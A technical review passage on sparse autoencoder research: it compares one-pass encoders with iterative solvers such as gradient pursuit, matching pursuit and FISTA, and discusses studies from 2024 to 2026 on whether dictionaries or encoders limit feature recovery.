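In the appendix, dictionaries from less sparse SAEs again often did better. With gradient pursuit limited to about 10 features, a dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of around 100 beat one from an SAE trained to reach an L0 of 10. The best standard dictionary again came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99. This is probably the same SAE as in the April update, so the agreement is not an independent replication.

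But Rajamanoharan and colleagues now suggested that the result might be partly an artefact. Standard SAEs tend to have a fair number of very weak activations, which count towards L0 as much as strong ones do. An SAE with a nominal L0 of 99 may therefore rely on far fewer features, which would make it less surprising that its dictionary works well with 30. The Gated SAEs are consistent with this explanation, since their thresholds remove weak activations and their best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of only about 20 to 30.

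The artefact would affect the L0 reported for the best dictionary more than the dictionary's rank. Among the standard SAEs, a weaker L1 penalty still produced better directions than the penalties that gave very sparse SAEs. But the advice to train at several times the L0 one eventually wants becomes doubtful, especially for SAEs that already remove their weak activations.

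## Later tests, October 2024 to 2026

The Gated SAE appendix suggested that ITO helps less as encoders improve. In October 2024, Engels and colleagues tried ITO on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on its Gemma 2 language models. These are JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each feature and are less prone to shrinkage than the SAEs in the April test.

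### A small gain on Gemma Scope

Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit on the dictionaries of the layer 20 Gemma 2 9B SAEs with an L0 of about 60. For each token, they set the number of features to exactly match the number the SAE's own encoder had used. This removed the handicap that a fixed k had imposed in the April test.

Gradient pursuit lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of variation the reconstruction misses, by 3 to 5%. The paper does not specify whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If an SAE misses 25% of the variation, a relative reduction of 4% would leave 24%, while a drop of 4 percentage points would leave 21%. The figure also cannot be compared directly with the April plots, because they showed loss recovered rather than FVU.

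Engels and colleagues had found that a linear function of the activation x could predict about half of the SAE's error vector, x − x̂. They called the rest nonlinear error and were mainly interested in that part. Larger dictionaries reduced the linear part, but at this layer the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given L0, so it probably does not consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn. Gradient pursuit also left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, which suggests that a weak encoder was not the main cause. A weak encoder could have produced nonlinear error because mistakes in choosing features depend on the activation in a complicated way.

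They hypothesise that gradient pursuit mostly removed "easy" linear errors such as shrinkage. For example, if an SAE always returned 0.9x for an input x, its error would be 0.1x, which is a linear function of x. Correcting that error would lower the total FVU without changing the nonlinear part.

Engels and colleagues note that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. This is weak evidence of shrinkage, because even an SAE with perfectly fitted strengths returns shorter vectors when its reconstructions omit part of the activation. If the best-fitting reconstruction misses 19% of an activation's squared length, it is √0.81 = 0.9 times as long. A better test would rescale the encoder's strengths first and then measure how much of the gain remains, as Google DeepMind did for its own SAEs in 2024.

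### Why a one-pass encoder must sometimes fail

The gap between an encoder and the best sparse code may be small, but the theorem that O'Neill and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, means that it can't be zero. The theorem concerns N features, of which at most K are active at once, stored in M dimensions. It assumes that:

- K is at least 2;
- M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K);
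- the map from features to activations roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors (the restricted isometry property), so different sparse codes give different activations.

Under these conditions, a good enough algorithm can recover the features, apart from their signs, but a linear map followed by a ReLU can't do so for every input.

The proof needs only inputs with one or two active features. Let w_ij be the score that the encoder gives feature j when feature i is present alone at strength 1. To get single features right, every w_ii must be 1, and every other score must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes it. Now suppose that features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1. The map is linear, so the scores add up, and feature 1 gets

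1 + w₂₁

The correct answer is still 1, so w₂₁ must be exactly zero. The same is true of every other pair, so the table of scores is an N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But the encoder computes all its scores from an activation with M dimensions, so the table's rank is at most M, which is smaller than N. The encoder therefore gets some input wrong.

Negative interference is harmless when a feature is absent, because the ReLU sets negative scores to zero, but it lowers the feature's strength when the feature is present. The argument also applies to JumpReLU, which returns every score above the threshold unchanged, so the scores of active features still have to be exactly right. It need not apply to an encoder with a hidden layer or to an iterative algorithm.

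The theorem requires exact answers on all possible sparse inputs, so an encoder that failed on only a few rare combinations would still count as having a gap. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical work reached more favourable conclusions about one-layer encoders because it used a weaker standard. It showed that such an encoder can identify the active features with high probability if it starts close to the right dictionary and the inputs are random.

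### ITO with a known dictionary and a learned one

O'Neill and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Most of the experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between the strength of each learned feature and that of the true feature paired with it. A perfect method scores 1.

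When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, ITO had the highest MCC, and MLP encoders, which have a hidden layer, scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary SAE encoder. But when each method learned its own dictionary, ITO scored about the same as the SAE and the MLP. Full sparse coding, which solves for the strengths iteratively during training as well as at inference, scored more than 10% higher than the others.

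This suggests that a better solver helps little with the dictionary an SAE has learned. O'Neill and colleagues did not test Smith's method directly, because they used gradient descent with an L1 penalty instead of gradient pursuit. They warn that a matching pursuit method might have done better.

They then compared an ordinary SAE, an SAE with an MLP encoder and an iterative sparse coding method on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Each had 16,896 features and was trained on 406 million tokens. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 features from each, based on the ten tokens that activated each feature most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each explanation to judge whether the feature was active in new examples. The median F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for the other two.

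The MLP result counts against the idea that only a simple encoder can produce interpretable features. It doesn't show whether the language model uses those features, which was Anthropic's original concern. It is also weak evidence about ITO, because the MLP was used throughout training and shaped its own dictionary. The iterative method is closer to ITO, and its features were no more interpretable than the SAE's, although O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning.

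### Dictionaries made from activations

A strong solver might work well enough with a dictionary that takes much less compute to build. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, built their dictionary without an autoencoder. Their method goes through a set of activations and reconstructs each one from the current dictionary by matching pursuit. If the squared error is above a chosen threshold, the method scales the activation to length one and adds it to the dictionary.

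Each dictionary entry is thus the language model's activation on a particular token of a particular prompt, which gives it a ready-made label. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B, an entry from the token "surprising" responded to words about surprise and amazement. But the labels can mislead. An entry from the token "a" responded most strongly to offers of help, especially with students' homework.

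The method takes about 1% of the time and data needed to train an SAE. Building a dictionary for GPT-2 Small took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card.

Leask and colleagues compared loss recovered on three language models. On two small Pythia models, their dictionaries generally recovered more loss than the original ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs, a later design that keeps only the k highest-scoring features on each input. On Gemma 2 2B, the dictionaries did substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues do not recommend their method for most uses where good SAEs already exist. The dictionary is the likely cause of the shortfall, because matching pursuit is a stronger solver than an SAE's encoder.

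### Training with an iterative encoder

Smith had suggested using an algorithm like gradient pursuit during training, so that the dictionary and the solver could adapt to each other, and others later built SAEs of this kind. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues studied SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that ordinary one-pass encoders implicitly rely on features being nearly at right angles. Their alternative, the Matching Pursuit SAE, uses matching pursuit instead of a separate encoder, and training adjusts the dictionary through all of the algorithm's steps.

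Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested whether this finds truer features. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. To make the data more realistic, they had some features occur together more often than chance and others appear only when a more general feature was present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained several kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 features, on 200 million activations.

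Matching Pursuit SAEs achieved better reconstructions without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say these SAEs exploit "superposition noise", the interference between overlapping directions. An absent feature can match part of the residual by chance, and a solver that keeps searching the residual will find such matches. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many entries as there were true features, so when an active feature had no entry of its own, the solver had to reconstruct it from other entries.

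Matryoshka SAEs showed the reverse pattern, matching the true features best despite poor reconstructions. Training forces the first part of their dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages general features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that both patterns also appear in SAEs trained on real language models, where Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful the features are. A similar trade-off appears in vision models. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* describes SAEs that take neighbouring image patches into account. They recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but reconstructed real activations less accurately.

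A small amount of iteration may still help. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a follow-up post about the same benchmark, describes a search for better designs by Anthropic's model Claude. The best SAE in the original tests had an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting the true features. Claude's design, developed with occasional human hints, reached 0.97, matching a classifier trained on the correct answers.

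One of Claude's five main changes was an encoder based on LISTA, a 2010 method for approximating sparse coding with a neural network. It works as follows:

1. The encoder scores every feature and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
2. It computes the residual that these features leave.
3. It scores the features again on the residual, adds 0.3 times the result to the original scores, and makes a new selection.

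One round of correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well. The increase from 0.88 to 0.97 came from all the changes together, so it does not measure the effect of the encoder alone. The author suspected that Claude had partly tuned the design to this one artificial dataset. Early results on language models were mixed, and the setting of 0.3 did not seem to work there at all.

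A commenter under the post had used Claude on the same task and reported an F1 score of 0.989 with a correction that needs no retraining. For each feature the encoder activates, the method checks whether removing it would make the reconstruction noticeably worse. If not, it sets the feature to zero. This removed about a third of the active features. Like ITO, the method leaves the dictionary unchanged, but it is less able to fit noise because it can only remove features the encoder activated, whereas gradient pursuit can add new ones. The commenter had not tested the method on a real language model.

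### Testing the dictionary and the solver separately

In March 2026, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues investigated whether SAEs fail because of their encoders or their dictionaries, in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They again used artificial data with known features, usually ten active at a time, and varied the total number of features from 50 to 10,000. They reserved some combinations of features for the test data to see how the methods performed on unfamiliar inputs.

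For each trained SAE, the researchers kept the dictionary and computed the feature strengths in three ways: with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA starting from all strengths at zero, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's output. FISTA is an iterative algorithm that minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. All three methods gave an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. When the researchers instead used FISTA to learn a new dictionary, the MCC rose to between 0.75 and 0.95, except with very large numbers of features. With the true dictionary, FISTA was nearly perfect at every size.

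Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the dictionary. Many of the SAEs' directions were far from the true ones, and no solver can recover a feature if the dictionary has no direction close to it. This agrees with the earlier finding by O'Neill and colleagues that ITO helps with a known dictionary but not with a learned one. David Klindt is an author of both papers. Their conclusion is also compatible with the April 2024 result, since better reconstructions need not come from the right features.

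But the SAEs in this experiment were poor. In the smaller settings, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of all features, although only ten were present. By comparison, the Gemma Scope SAEs activate about 60 out of 16,000 or more. TopK SAEs, which cap the number of active features, did much better. With 100 features, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, and their own encoders achieved an MCC of about 0.87. This advantage disappeared at larger sizes, but those tests had very little training data. With 5,000 features and 5,000 training examples, each feature appeared only about ten times.

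Replacing the encoder also helped more than the main comparison suggests. FISTA's penalty there was 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried a range of penalties with 5,000 features, the best raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, which was still far below what FISTA achieved with the true dictionary. The experiment therefore supports the view that the dictionary matters more than the encoder, but not the claim that the encoder doesn't matter.

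The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested usefulness instead, by training simple classifiers on eight text datasets using activations from Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers that used FISTA with its own learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, barely above the 95.6% for raw activations, while those that used a TopK SAE averaged 94.6%. The FISTA method changed both the dictionary and the solver, so its advantage over the SAE can't be attributed to either one alone.

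### The March 2025 decision

Google DeepMind's team had run into the same problem by March 2025, when it announced that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because SAEs had done badly on practical tasks. Its main example was detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, beat classifiers based on SAE features, particularly on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The team based its decision on these results, not on a finding that the encoders were too weak. A weak encoder could have contributed to the results, since a classifier based on SAE features can only use what the encoder detects. But the probes used neither an encoder nor a dictionary, so the comparison could not isolate the encoder's effect.
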